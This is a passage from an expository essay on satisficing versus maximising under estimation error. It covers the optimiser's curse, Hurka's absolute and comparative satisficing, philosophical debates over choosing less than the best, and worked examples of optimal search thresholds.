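# Satisficing and maximising when the value of each option is only estimated

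## Choosing between options whose value is only estimated

Satisficing and maximising are two rules for choosing among options. A maximiser takes the highest-ranked option, while a satisficer takes one that is good enough, even if a better one is available. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon proposed satisficing in the 1950s as a more realistic account of choice than the one economists then used, and philosophers, computer scientists and management researchers have since adopted it. Both rules need a value for each option. In practice that value is nearly always an estimate and contains some error, so the option with the highest estimate may not be the best, and one that looks good enough may fall short.

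An option here is anything the decision-maker can choose, such as a bet, a house or a grant to a charity. A plan is an option with several steps.

### Risk and estimation error

Many options are gambles, and the standard way to value a gamble in decision theory is to calculate its expected utility. Decision theorists give each possible outcome a probability p and a utility u (a number for how much the decision-maker wants it), multiply the two and add up the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* explains that a person whose preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions will choose as though she were maximising expected utility.

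Michael Byron's introduction to *Satisficing and Maximizing* gives a racetrack example. A bettor with $10 can keep it, bet it on Toodle-oo at 4 to 1, or bet it on the long shot Beetlebaum at 24 to 1. A win pays $50 on Toodle-oo and $250 on Beetlebaum, stake included, and the odds imply chances of 0.2 and 0.04. If utility equals money in hand after the race, all three options have an expected value of $10, since 0.2 × 50 and 0.04 × 250 both equal 10. That figure already accounts for the fact that the bettor will probably lose on either horse. Byron instead values the two bets at $2 and 40 cents, because he counts a lost stake as minus $10 while counting the money kept as plus $10.

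Now suppose the oddsmakers have misjudged the horses, and Toodle-oo's chance of winning is really 0.25 and Beetlebaum's is 0.03. The first bet is then worth $12.50 and the second $7.50, not the $10 estimated for each. This estimation error is a mistake in the expected utility itself. It differs from risk, which is the spread of an option's possible outcomes and which a correct expected utility fully accounts for. Over thousands of such races, the luck of single bets on Beetlebaum would average out, but the bettor would still end up with about $7.50 for every $10 staked.

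Errors of this kind are hard to avoid because, as Smith and Winkler (2006) observe in *The Optimizer's Curse*, an analysis made with limited resources is never perfect. The probabilities may be wrong, as at the racetrack, or the utilities may be. The calculation may also be too long to finish. Chess has roughly 10^120 possible games, so any player has to judge a move on a partial search (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs 2022, *Satisficing*). In some choices, the inputs are little more than guesses. Schmidtz (2004), in *Satisficing as a Humanly Rational Strategy*, imagines a man deciding whether to fight for a cause or stay with a family that needs him. The man could invent probabilities and utilities for the outcomes, but Schmidtz sees no reason to trust the formula when its inputs are unknown.

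### The standard model

Some notation makes it possible to say exactly what error does to a choice. The true value of an option, written v, is how good the option really is in expectation, given all the risks it carries. It is not the way things happen to turn out. In the online essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* it is the figure an executive would calculate if she had unlimited time, money and computing resources. What she has in fact is three months and $50,000, and the figure she gets from that limited study is the estimate, written s. The difference between the two is the error, e:

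s = v + e

At the racetrack, the bet on Beetlebaum had an estimate of 10, a true value of 7.5 and an error of 2.5.

Statisticians call errors of this sort noise and describe them with a probability distribution. Noise is unbiased if it averages zero for each option before any selection takes place. If more and more teams of analysts independently studied the same project, the average of their estimates would then approach the project's true value. But an option chosen for having the highest estimate tends to turn out worse than that estimate, even when the noise is unbiased, an effect known as the optimiser's curse.

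The standard model is a small invented case in which a foundation has ten candidate projects and money for one. The projects' true values follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A value of 0 therefore means an ordinary project, not a useless one, and about two thirds of projects have values between -1 and 1. The foundation's analysts estimate each project's value once. Their errors are independent of one another and of the true values, and also follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Because the errors vary as much as the true values do, the estimates are informative but far from reliable.

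The foundation's prior is what it believes about a project before seeing the estimate, expressed as a probability distribution over the true value. In the standard model, the prior is the bell curve from which the true values come. The foundation can combine the prior with the estimate to get the posterior mean, the true value it should expect on average. If the estimate is 2, the posterior mean is 1, halfway between the estimate and the value of an ordinary project, because the prior and the noise are equally wide. The posterior mean is below the estimate even though the noise is unbiased, because an estimate of 2 could come from a good project with an accurate estimate or a middling project with a lucky one, and the second is more common.

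Under naive maximising, the foundation funds the project with the highest uncorrected estimate. Under satisficing, it funds any project whose estimate is good enough. "Good enough" can mean either above a fixed threshold or close to the best available, a distinction drawn by the philosopher Thomas Hurka.

Rules are usually compared by their regret, which is the true value of the best option minus the true value of the option chosen. In the standard model, the best of ten projects has a true value of 1.54 on average. A foundation that chose at random would get a project with a true value of 0 on average, so its average regret would be 1.54. A foundation that could see the true values would have no regret.

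Three made-up projects show how the quantities fit together. The foundation sees only the column of estimates.

| Project | True value (v) | Error (e) | Estimate (s) | Regret if funded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.4 | −0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | +1.5 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| C | −0.5 | +0.2 | −0.3 | 1.9 |

A naive maximiser funds B and gives up 1.1 units of value. A satisficer with a threshold of 0.5 who reads the files in alphabetical order and stops at the first that passes funds A, the best of the three. If B came before A, she would fund B. Which rule does better depends on their average results over all the values and errors the model allows, so one example with hand-picked figures cannot settle it.

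For simplicity, the model treats all ten estimates as equally noisy, whereas a real foundation would know some projects much better than others. Very large errors are rare in the model, and only about one error in twenty exceeds two units. Because the errors are independent, the model also excludes mistakes common to all ten estimates, such as an inflated figure for a benefit that every project aims at. A mistake that added the same amount to every estimate would not change the ranking, but it could lift poor projects over a fixed threshold.

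The standard model's largest simplification is that the foundation knows the distributions. Artinger and colleagues keep the word "uncertainty" for much harder problems, in which nobody can list in advance everything that might happen. They cite the statistician Leonard Savage's example of planning a picnic.

### Why Simon proposed satisficing

Simon proposed satisficing because he wanted an account of rational choice that fit the information and computing power people actually have, not because of estimation error. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he criticised the "economic man" of traditional theory, who knows his options well, has stable preferences and can calculate which option ranks highest on his own scale. To choose that way, a person must foresee the possible outcomes, assign a payoff to each, rank the payoffs and, in most versions of the theory, attach probabilities.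 Simon saw no evidence that people do this, or can do it, in choices of any complexity.

Simon's main simplification was to reduce payoffs to two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. He called the threshold between them the aspiration level, a term borrowed from psychology. Someone selling a house might set it at $15,000. Simon anticipated the objection that any sensible seller prefers $25,000 to $16,000 even if both are satisfactory. He replied that offers often arrive one at a time, so the seller must answer one before seeing the next, and that a two-valued scale can be a fair approximation when each extra dollar matters less than the last.

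With payoffs simplified in this way, a person looks for an option whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory and takes the first one he finds, ignoring probabilities. Byron's racetrack example shows how far this rule can depart from expected utility. Suppose the bettor is satisfied with a win of more than $100, and also with losing his $10, since he will at least have had a chance at a large prize, but not with a $50 win or with staying out. Under Simon's rule, he then bets on Beetlebaum without calculating anything. In a draft of the paper for the RAND Corporation, Simon (1953) also considered a rule closer to the one in the standard model, under which a person accepts an option if its expected payoff reaches some constant k.

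Satisficing can greatly reduce the work of choosing. Simon tried it on chess positions in which the next sixteen moves, eight by each side, allowed about 10^24 legal variations. He looked for a clearly winning line rather than the best one, and had to examine fewer than a hundred variations. In his account, a person can also hold separate aspiration levels for things with no common measure, such as the salary, climate and prestige of a job.

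The threshold, or aspiration level, rises when the searcher finds satisfactory options easily and falls when they are hard to find, so the search will probably end with a choice. A more persistent searcher may instead keep the level unchanged and continue looking.

Simon (1978) gave much the same reason more than twenty years later in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*. He said that management scientists have to build models that a computer can solve with the data available. They can simplify the model until they can compute the optimum, or keep more of the real world in it and accept a decision that is good enough and can be found with a reasonable amount of computation. Simon had remarked in 1955 that people's simplifications create a gap between their model and reality, and he thought the gap explained a good deal about how organisations behave. But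 he treated this error as a consequence of limited minds, and did not propose the threshold as a protection against it.

### A standard and a procedure

Simon's case for satisficing leaves open whether maximising is wrong as an ideal or merely impractical. Answering that requires distinguishing a standard, which is a test for judging choices, from a procedure, which is a way of making them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to arithmetic, where Peano's axioms set the standard for correct sums but are no guide to teaching children to add. It also reports that Simon and the statistician I. J. Good, who made a similar point about the effort of calculation in 1952, both initially kept expected utility as the standard. Simon later drew a related contrast in the title of *From substantive to procedural rationality*.

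A satisficing procedure can be the best choice by a maximising standard. Byron mentions people who sell a car for a reasonable price because holding out for the best price would take time they would rather spend on other things. Anyone who takes the value of that time into account can approve of the sale on maximising grounds.

In a more exact case in Simon's appendix, the house seller knows the probability distribution of future offers and sets an acceptance price for each day to maximise the expected sale price. Simon showed that the best acceptance price on any day equals what the seller can expect to get by refusing that day's offer and using the best acceptance prices afterwards. Suppose that one offer comes each day for three days, that every figure between $10,000 and $20,000 is equally likely, and that the house must be sold by the third day.

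- On day three the seller takes whatever comes, on average $15,000.
- On day two she should therefore accept anything above $15,000. Half of all offers pass, at an average of $17,500, and in the other half of cases she goes on to day three. Her expected price at the start of day two is $16,250.
- On day one her threshold is accordingly $16,250, and the expected price of the whole procedure is about $16,950.

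The seller looks like a satisficer because she accepts the first offer that is good enough. But her thresholds come from maximising, and they gain her nearly $2,000 over accepting the first one she receives. Simon added that a real seller seldom knows the distribution of offers, so she will start with a high price, watch the offers and adjust. He thought most people were capable of this kind of rationality.

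In the standard model, the true value of the funded project determines how good the choice was, while naive maximising and satisficing are procedures for choosing the project. Simon's reasons for preferring satisficing have little force there, because the analysts have already produced all ten estimates in a common unit, and finding the highest takes hardly more effort than finding one above a threshold. If satisficing has an advantage in such a case, it must come from how errors in the estimates affect which project each procedure selects.

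## Two meanings of "good enough": above a threshold, or close to the best

In the 1980s the philosopher Michael Slote used satisficing to make consequentialism less demanding. Consequentialists judge acts by their consequences, and most hold that people must bring about the best consequences they can. Slote asked only for consequences that are good enough. Hurka (1990), in *Two kinds of satisficing*, objected that "good enough" is ambiguous. It can mean above some fixed level of goodness, which Hurka called absolute-level satisficing, or reasonably close to the best outcome available, which he called comparative satisficing. He restated the distinction in 2004 in *Satisficing and Substantive Values*, a chapter of the collection that Byron edited, and noted there that Slote makes claims of both kinds.

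### The rules

Rogers (2010), in *In Defense of a Version of Satisficing Consequentialism*, repeats a formal statement of each view by the philosopher Ben Bradley. Both statements assume that the values of the options are known. In the notation used so far, with M for the value of the best available option, they come to this:

- **Absolute-level rule.** For some fixed number n, an option is permissible if and only if v ≥ n or v = M. A person may take any option worth at least n, and must take the best one if none reaches n.
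- **Comparative rule, additive form.** For some fixed number d greater than zero, an option is permissible if and only if v + d ≥ M. A person may take any option within d of the best.

As Hurka describes it, comparative satisficing requires a person to achieve some reasonable percentage of the largest improvement he could make. If b is the value of the situation he starts from, M is the value of the best option and p is the percentage, an option of value v is permissible when v ≥ b + p(M − b). Tucker's *Satisficing and Motivated Submaximization (in the Philosophy of Religion)* gives a simpler version in which an option must be at least 90% as good as the best. If the best is worth 100, an option worth 92 passes and one worth 50 fails. With the same percentage, the two rules agree when the starting point is worth zero and can differ otherwise.

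Only the absolute rule needs the extra clause about taking the best option. A fixed threshold can be higher than the value of every available option, and without the clause every choice would then be wrong. Under the comparative rule, the best option always passes because an option only has to be close enough to the best.

Vallentyne (2006), in *Against Maximizing Act-Consequentialism*, points out that if a satisficing theory permits one option, it permits every option of equal or greater value. Each of the two rules therefore sets a cut-off, and someone who always takes the best option complies with both. But neither rule specifies which permitted option to take. Simon's searcher takes the first he finds, while another satisficer might pick at random or choose the cheapest, so two people with the same threshold can get quite different results.

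### Three cases

Suppose a housing association can leave a block of flats as it is or carry out one of four repair programmes, which would raise the residents' welfare by 10, 20, 30 or 40 points. A donor will pay for any of them, so cost plays no part. The absolute threshold is 50 points. The additive rule permits any option within 10 points of the best, and the percentage rule requires at least 75% of the largest possible improvement.

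| Starting value | Values of the five options | Absolute rule permits | Both comparative rules permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5, 15, 25, 35, 45 | 45 only | 35, 45 |
| 20 | 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 | 50, 60 | 50, 60 |
| 55 | 55, 65, 75, 85, 95 | all five | 85, 95 |

In the first case, the residents will stay below the threshold whatever the association does, so the absolute rule requires the largest programme, as maximising would. The comparative rules also permit the second largest. In the second case, the association can lift the residents from well below the threshold to a little above it, and all the rules permit the two largest programmes. In the third case, the residents are already above the threshold, so the absolute rule permits the association to do nothing, but the comparative rules still require a gain of at least 30 points.

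Hurka describes this pattern. The comparative rules give the same answer each time because the possible gains are the same. The absolute rule becomes more lenient as the residents' starting position improves.

The rules' exact agreement in the middle case depends on the figures. If the residents started at 12, the best programme would take them to 52 and the next best to 42, so the absolute rule would permit only the best, while the comparative rules would permit both. The additive rule's cut-off is always M − 10, where M is the value of the best option. The absolute rule's cut-off is 50, or M if M is lower. The two cut-offs are equal when M is 60, the threshold of 50 plus the permitted distance of 10. The absolute rule is more demanding when M is below 60, and the additive rule is more demanding when M is above 60.

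The two comparative rules agree throughout the table, but they can differ when the stakes change. Because the additive rule allows a fixed margin, it is more lenient than the percentage rule when the largest possible gain is small and stricter when it is large. If the largest possible gain were only 8 points, the additive rule would permit doing nothing, while the percentage rule would still require a gain of 6. If it were 400 points, the additive rule would require a gain of 390 and the percentage rule only 300.

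A theory can also combine the absolute and comparative tests. Tucker describes a hybrid that requires an option to pass both, and says that Slote has at least flirted with it. This hybrid would permit only the two largest programmes for the residents who start at 55. Hurka instead takes Slote's claims to suggest a theory that relaxes maximising in both ways. If passing either test were enough, the association could stop at 35 in the first case and do nothing in the third.

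Suppose that, in the third case, one more option would lower the residents' welfare from 55 to 51. Bradley's formal rule permits it because the result is still above 50. Hurka said only that nobody has to improve a situation that is already above the threshold. Rogers argues that Bradley misread this as freedom to do anything, and prefers a version in which the agent may leave a good situation unimproved but may not make it worse. The formal rule is convenient for comparing options, but it is more permissive than the view Hurka seems to have had in mind.

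### Snacks, pain and the duties of Bach

Hurka tests the two kinds of satisficing against intuitions about particular cases, and he thinks their plausibility depends on what the good consists of. On a subjective view, a person's good is a state such as pleasure, happiness or the satisfaction of desires. On an objective or perfectionist view, it includes things like knowledge, achievement and virtue, which have value however much the person wants or enjoys them. Either view can be combined with either kind of satisficing, but Hurka finds some combinations much more plausible than others.

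Hurka's main example for subjective goods comes from Slote. Someone has had a good lunch and is no longer hungry, but she would still enjoy a chocolate bar or a soft drink, and both are free nearby. A maximising view implies that it is wrong for her not to get one, which Hurka finds implausible. A bystander has no duty to fetch her a snack either, though he would have a duty to help if she were miserable. Hurka concludes that morality does not require anyone to make people happier once they are reasonably content.

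Fetching the chocolate may still be good. Vallentyne separates reasons that affect whether an act is permissible from reasons that affect only how desirable it is. Wrapping his wife's birthday present carefully is desirable because it would make her happier, but he does nothing wrong if he wraps it badly. On a satisficing view, the value of consequences stops affecting permissibility above some adequate level, even though more value is still better.

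Hurka argues against comparative satisficing with the case of a person in intense pain, which someone else could relieve completely without giving anything up. The comparative view implies that the helper does nothing wrong by relieving only a reasonable percentage of the pain. It also implies that, under a 75% rule, a helper who could relieve a hundred people in equal pain may leave twenty-five of them untreated. Hurka finds these implications unacceptable and therefore rejects comparative satisficing for subjective goods.

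The absolute rule does better here only if the threshold is in the right place. If a life must be free of pain to count as good enough, the helper has to relieve all the pain. If a life with a dull ache is good enough, the absolute rule also lets him stop early, so the example supports a high threshold as much as it supports the absolute rule. The two comparative rules also differ in how they handle the two tests. The percentage rule requires the contented person to get most of the pleasure available from a snack, however small, while an additive rule lets her stay where she is if its margin is larger than that pleasure. The additive rule still fails the pain test, because it lets the helper leave some pain unrelieved, but no more than its margin.

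The snack example is also less clear than it looks, because fetching a free snack takes some effort. Jamieson and Elliot (2009), in *Progressive Consequentialism*, suggest that people sometimes accept a lesser benefit because the greater one has an additional drawback. If an agent can deliver either of two benefits with the same effort and certainty, they cannot see how it could be right to knowingly deliver the slightly smaller one. Rogers has a similar example of a man relaxing on a bench, and he considers the trouble of getting up, walking to the stand and asking for a candy bar significant compared with so slight a pleasure. A maximiser who took that trouble into account might also stay on the bench.

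Hurka's examples for objective goods are Bach and Einstein. He assumes that people have a duty to develop their talents for its own sake. Someone as gifted as Bach or Einstein could reach any ordinary threshold of achievement with little effort, and the absolute rule would then excuse him from doing more. Hurka finds this counterintuitive, since the duty seems to apply at least as strongly to the most talented. He considers the reply that people are really thinking of the music or physics the rest of the world would lose. He grants that this loss is a separate reason to develop one's talents, but thinks the duty to oneself remains without it. Comparative satisficing is less objectionable here, because it still requires Bach to achieve a good part of what he could, but Hurka prefers maximising.

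Hurka finds some support in ordinary language. People can be simply happy or simply content, whereas "excellence" and "perfection" suggest going as far as possible, and the Olympic motto calls for being faster, not reasonably fast. Aristotle and Wilhelm von Humboldt both described the perfectionist ideal in maximising terms, while all of Slote's examples motivating satisficing concern subjective goods. This is evidence of how people think about these values, and Hurka does not treat it as proof. He concludes that, on balance, the absolute version of satisficing suits subjective goods and maximising suits perfectionist ones, and that the comparative version is implausible for subjective goods. He allows that satisficing and maximising each have some plausibility for both kinds of good.

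Other philosophers think that both versions fail as moral rules. Rogers recounts a case by Timothy Mulgan in which a runaway trolley with ten passengers is heading for a cliff. Mary can stop it by throwing a heavy sandbag onto the track, or by shooting a bystander so that his body blocks it. If saving ten people by killing one is good enough, whether by a fixed standard or by closeness to the best result, she may shoot him. Weber (2025), in *When Enough Is Not Enough*, objects more generally that the value of an outcome is a poor guide to how hard it is to bring about. A low threshold allows people to skip easy acts that would do enormous good, and a high one can require great sacrifices for very little extra benefit.

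In all these arguments, the values of the options are known. Tucker calls this a "transparent situation", in which the agent knows exactly what the options are and how they rank. The question is then whether someone who can see a better option may decline it. Slote and Philip Pettit disagreed on the related question of whether declining it can be rational.

The foundation in the standard model, by contrast, sees only estimates, so it can pass over the highest one without knowingly rejecting the best project. Intuitions about chocolate bars and pain relief can't be used to tell which rule would give it better projects on average. A moral case for satisficing also wouldn't commit the foundation to using it to choose projects. On Weber's account, moral permissibility concerns when blame is appropriate, and a utilitarian can satisfice about blame while maximising about what there is most reason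 to do.

### What each rule needs to measure

Hurka's distinction is still useful to the foundation because the two rules require different information about value. The absolute rule needs only the least precise kind of scale, a ranking of the options that shows where the threshold falls. Someone looking for work could decide to accept any job at least as good as her present one, without saying how much better or worse any job is. The same jobs would pass if she converted their scores and the threshold to a different scale that kept the same order.

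The absolute rule does need a threshold that means something. For a house seller who owes $15,000, that price is a natural threshold, because a lower one would leave her in debt. Many thresholds have no such basis. Jamieson and Elliot see this as the central problem of satisficing as a moral theory, and they ask why anyone should have to bring about 20% of what is best and not 19.9% or 20.1%. Their example is a percentage, but the same question applies to a fixed number of points. In the standard model, a threshold of 0.5 means half a standard deviation better than an ordinary project, but the model contains no reason to call that good enough.

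The additive rule also needs differences in value to be comparable. Being within 10 points of the best has a consistent meaning only if the gap between 85 and 95 is the same size as the gap between 35 and 45, which a ranking cannot show. The rule does not need a true zero, because adding 100 points to every option leaves the gaps unchanged. Doubling every value does not change the choice either, if the permitted distance also doubles. The rule therefore suits the utilities of decision theory, whose zero and unit are arbitrary, like those of the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

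A percentage rule also needs a zero point. Under Tucker's 90% rule, an option worth 85 fails if the best option is worth 100. If the zero point is moved so that the same options are worth 185 and 200, the first is worth 92.5% of the best and passes, though neither option has changed. If the best option is worth −100, the threshold is 90% of that, or −90, and even the best option fails.

The standard model has this problem because zero stands for an ordinary project and about half of all projects have negative values. The foundation would have to decide what counts as a worthless project before it could apply the 90% rule.

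Hurka's percentage of the largest improvement avoids the arbitrary zero because it measures every option from the starting point, but somebody has to choose that starting point. Jamieson and Elliot examine the choice in detail for their own theory, on which an act is right if it improves the world. The obvious starting point is the present state of things, but another is what would happen if the agent did nothing. Suppose a polluted river has a value of 50 today and will rise to 80 because of other people's work, and one more volunteer could raise it to 90. If we measure from today, the largest improvement is 40 points, and a 75% rule requires only that the river reach 80, so she doesn't have to help. If we measure from what would happen without her, the largest improvement is 10 points, and she has to get the river to 87.5.

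If the river were instead about to fall to 10 and she could hold it at 40, nothing she did would improve on today's value of 50, though her help would matter a great deal. Jamieson and Elliot reject the present-day baseline because of cases like these. They are also dissatisfied with the "did nothing" baseline, which gives moral weight to whether someone acts or refrains from acting, a distinction consequentialists usually reject. They settle on the value the world would have if the agent did not exist, though they admit that this too has odd results. A naturally kind person could suppress her good inclinations, do less good than she would have done without thinking about morality, and still count as having improved the world. For the foundation, the value of making no grant is probably the most practical baseline, but the standard model does not specify it.

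The comparative rules also need a value for the best option. A house seller with a fixed threshold can judge each offer as it arrives, but she can't tell whether an offer is within $1,000 of the best until she has seen the others or has some other way of knowing how high they will go. The foundation has estimates for all ten projects, so it can apply either kind of rule. However, its figure for the best project is also an estimate, and an error in it can move the cut-off for the other nine.

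## Whether it can be rational to choose less than the best

Suppose two buyers make firm offers for a house at the same moment, one of $200,000 and the other of $210,000. The owner would be content with either but prefers the larger. Schmidtz (1992) argues in *Rationality within Reason* that she cannot justify taking $200,000 by saying that it is satisfactory, because $210,000 is satisfactory too. A feature that both offers share gives her no reason to choose one over the other. Many critics of satisficing apply the same reasoning whenever a person knows how her options rank.

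### The argument against satisficing

The critics' argument runs as follows:

1. The agent judges that option A is better than option B overall.
2. That judgement gives her more reason to choose A than to choose B.
3. She can therefore choose B rationally only if she has a countervailing reason, which means a separate reason that counts against A.
4. If she has such a reason and chooses B because of it, she is weighing reasons against each other. She is not choosing B because it is good enough.

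If the argument works, someone who knowingly takes the lesser option is either irrational or not satisficing. Tucker names the argument's two claims about reasons in *How to Think About Satisficing*. Sufficiency is the claim that a better option always gives some reason to choose it. Necessity is the claim that choosing the lesser option then requires a countervailing reason.

The word "overall" can cause confusion. If the owner is fond of the lower bidder, $210,000 is the better price but may not be the better offer overall. Once the ranking includes everything she cares about, it is hard to see what could count against the top option, and Tucker notes that many critics think nothing could. Other philosophers hold that some considerations, such as people's rights, affect what a person should choose without affecting how good the outcomes are. On their view, she can have a reason to decline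 the best outcome, but declining it for that reason is not satisficing.

### Slote's moderate people

Slote thinks a person can reasonably want less than the best. In a 1989 book that Schmidtz discusses, Slote describes a house seller who accepts the first good offer, although he could wait a few days for a higher one without loss or risk. The seller isn't anxious and doesn't dislike haggling, but he wanted only a good price and has one. Slote also describes a woman who wants to be a fine lawyer like her mother but has no wish to be the best lawyer she could be, although she has no reason to fear that more ambition would harm the rest of her life. He considers such people moderate and thinks their moderation needs no further reason, because rationality does not always require a reason for choosing one option over another.

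Schmidtz agrees that people often act sensibly without such a reason. A commuter who is late for a train may grab any blouse from the wardrobe, since comparing blouses would waste time. But she does not knowingly choose a worse blouse, because she has not compared them. Schmidtz also suspects that readers approve of Slote's house seller because they are thinking of real housing markets, where a seller who refuses a good offer may not get another. Slote can stipulate that his seller faces no such risk, but readers' intuition may still depend on it.

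Schmidtz gives several possible reasons for the lawyer's modest goal. Her mother's example is concrete, so she knows how to work towards it, and a limited ambition leaves more time for her children. A maximiser could accept all of these reasons. Schmidtz also distinguishes moderation, which concerns how much a person wants, from satisficing, which concerns how she pursues it. Someone determined to be a millionaire by thirty could be a satisficer with a very immoderate threshold.

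Before the book appeared, Pettit and Slote (1984) had already debated in *Satisficing consequentialism* whether a consequentialist could prefer satisficing to maximising. Pettit allowed that there can be good, though inconclusive, reasons to adopt satisficing as a policy, but he argued that without such a reason the policy is irrational for anyone, consequentialist or not.

The manuscript *We Are Optimizers* removes the search from Slote's example. Moe has five firm offers for his house, each 20% higher than the one before. He knows about all five at once and cares only about price. If he takes the fourth offer, he presumably prefers it to the third because the price is higher, and the same reasoning should lead him to the fifth. *We Are Optimizers* also concedes to Slote that a critic who simply equates the better price with the better reason has assumed what he set out to prove, that satisficing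 is irrational.

Tucker doubts that Slote rejects the critics' argument. On his reading, Slote's moderate agent always has a reason to choose the best option, but she declines it because she does not need more. Her lack of need is then a countervailing reason, so Slote accepts Necessity. The disagreement would be about whether "I don't need it" is a reason against having something or only a sign that the benefit is small.

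### Reasons that permit without requiring

Bradley objected in 2006 that satisficing permits people to do less good for no reason. For example, a fixed threshold of 50 lets the housing association cancel most of the largest repair programme for the residents who start at 55, leaving them at 65 instead of 95, even though this benefits no one.

Tucker thinks that critics and defenders often fail to address each other's claims because they mean different things by "satisficing". He calls someone a motivated submaximiser if she wants as much of some good as she can get but takes less because of a countervailing reason. She might put her family before strangers, or refuse to violate someone's rights. A satisficer, in Tucker's strict sense, wants only a certain amount of the good, wants that amount for its own sake, and takes a lesser option because it provides that amount. Tucker finds that nearly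 all the published defences of satisficing support only motivated submaximising, which agrees with the last step of the critics' argument.

Tucker still thinks that strict satisficing might be rational, because Necessity might be false. He distinguishes two kinds of strength a reason can have. The pain of an operation has requiring strength, because it makes having the operation wrong unless something outweighs the pain. The pleasure of a snack has justifying strength, because it makes eating the snack reasonable, but it may not make going without unreasonable. If some reasons justify a choice but never require it, a person can ignore them without needing an opposing reason.

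Tucker uses this idea to state what he takes to be the central claim of satisficing, which he calls Asymmetry. The extra value of a better option always justifies choosing it, but requires choosing it only when the lesser option is not good enough. Asymmetry would also give Moe an answer. If the third offer is too low and the fourth is good enough, he must move from the third to the fourth, but he may either stay at the fourth or move to the fifth.

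In his reply to Bradley, Tucker considers a choice between a life with 9 million units of well-being and one with 9 million and one. He says that 9 million units are an excellent reason to choose the first life. Both lives contain them, so they are equally a reason to choose the second and do not count against it. They make both choices acceptable. He compares this to a simple utilitarian who can give 50 units of well-being to either Joe or Jack. The same reason, a gain of 50 units, justifies helping either man.

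The comparison does not fully answer Bradley's objection, which was that the person who settles for 9 million units gives up one unit for nothing. The utilitarian loses nothing by helping Joe instead of Jack. Schmidtz's remark about the two house offers also applies, since both lives contain the 9 million units.

Tucker has a better answer to Byron and others' charge that a satisficer defeats her own purpose. The charge is true if she wants as much as possible, but if she only wants at least 9 million units, either life gives her what she wants. That aim is coherent but may still be a poor one, and Tucker does not claim to have shown that anyone should accept Asymmetry. He describes the result as a kind of stalemate, with no good arguments for or against strict satisficing.

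### Vague goals and endless improvement

In *Acting and satisficing*, Tenenbaum argues that defenders of satisficing face a dilemma. A general rule would allow people to choose any option simply because it is above some threshold. It would then be rational to choose the worse of two ice creams that cost the same, or the lower of two simultaneous offers for a house, which Tenenbaum finds extremely implausible. A restricted rule would allow satisficing only in certain circumstances, such as when holding out for a higher offer would mean weeks of worry. This is much more plausible, but a maximiser can agree with it, because she counts the worry as a reason not to hold out.

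Tenenbaum therefore looks for what he calls "proper" satisficing, a rule that is correct whether or not it helps to maximise anything. He finds it in long-term goals with vague boundaries. A woman might want to run a marathon and also love to sing. Singing for one more second before she goes out to train will not noticeably affect her fitness, and at every moment she would rather sing. If she always does what she prefers at that moment, she will never train, and she would find that unacceptable. She also cannot calculate the most she could sing and still run the marathon, because there is no precise limit, or at least none that she could know. She can only make sure that she trains enough and sings enough. Tenenbaum concludes that satisficing is sometimes right even for a perfectly rational agent with unlimited computing power.

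In other cases the values are precise, but there is always a better option. Schmidtz borrows an example from the philosopher John Pollock, in which an immortal owns a bottle of wine that improves so quickly that it is always worth waiting another day. If he always waits, he never drinks it, so Schmidtz thinks he should pick a date, perhaps New Year's Eve. The immortal can justify picking some date rather than waiting for ever, even though he can't justify choosing that date over the day after.

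The philosopher Roy Sorensen maintains that every choice is irrational when no option is best, though Tucker reports that many find it obvious that a person may choose some arbitrarily high value. Tucker counts this as motivated submaximising, because the person may still be aiming for as much as he can get and falls short only because there is no best option. The foundation in the standard model cannot justify choosing less than the best in this way, because one of its projects is the best.

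### Stopping a search

Satisficing is easier to defend when the agent has to look for her options. Schmidtz compares three people walking along a cafeteria counter. A satisficer takes the first meal that is nutritious and tasty enough. An optimiser keeps looking until she reaches the end or runs out of time, then takes the best meal she has seen. A subtler optimiser stops when she expects the gain from looking further to be worth less than the time and effort it would take. All three may end up with the same meal, but they need different information. The satisficer needs only a threshold, while the subtler optimiser must also know the chance of finding something better, how much better it would be and how much time and effort the search would take.

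When she does know these things, she can calculate her threshold. Suppose each option's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, there is no limit to the number of options, and examining each one costs c. If the best value so far is z, the next option will beat it with probability 1 − z, and will then be better by (1 − z)/2 on average. The expected gain from examining one more option is the product of the two:

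(1 − z)²/2

She should continue while this is greater than c. Setting it equal to c gives the value at which she should stop:

z = 1 − √(2c)

With a cost of 0.02, the threshold is 1 − √0.04, or 0.8. If the best option so far is worth 0.6, she can expect to gain 0.08 by examining another, four times the cost, so she should go on. If it is worth 0.9, the expected gain is only 0.005 and she should stop. She doesn't need to think more than one option ahead, because the best value found never falls, and so a search that is not worth continuing now will not become worth continuing later. Her threshold stays the same because she has no deadline, unlike Simon's house seller, whose threshold fell each day as her deadline approached.

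The next table shows, for various thresholds, what she would get on average by accepting the first option that reached the threshold, again losing 0.02 per option.

| Threshold | Average value accepted | Average number examined | Average value after search costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 2 | 0.710 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 3.3 | 0.783 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 5 | 0.800 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 10 | 0.750 |
| 0.95 | 0.975 | 20 | 0.575 |

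Someone who guessed a threshold of 0.7 would do almost as well as someone who calculated 0.8. Only a threshold that is much too high does serious damage, because the searcher then spends resources examining many options that she rejects.

These figures support a point that Schmidtz makes about toothpaste. A shopper could try to work out exactly when looking for a better brand stops being worthwhile, but the information she would need might be more trouble to gather than a better toothpaste is worth. She is better off with a rough idea of what is good enough. Schmidtz thinks satisficing also works well when people know exactly what they want. He mentions a man who listed the features he wanted in a house and resolved to buy the first one that had at least 85% of them. The first house he saw had 85%, and he bought it. Schmidtz thinks people who don't know what they want usually do better to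 set a time limit and then take what they like best.

Like Byron's car sellers, these people satisfice for reasons that a maximiser can accept. Schmidtz holds that satisficing is valuable only as a means to making life as a whole go as well as possible. The critics ask for a countervailing reason to choose less than the best, and saving time and effort is one.

### Searching without probabilities

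The threshold calculation assumed that the searcher knew how the values were distributed. In 2017 the economist Charles Manski proposed a model for people who know only a lower and an upper bound on the payoffs. *When and how to satisfice* (Hey, Permana and Rochanahastin, 2017) sets out the model and tests it in a laboratory.

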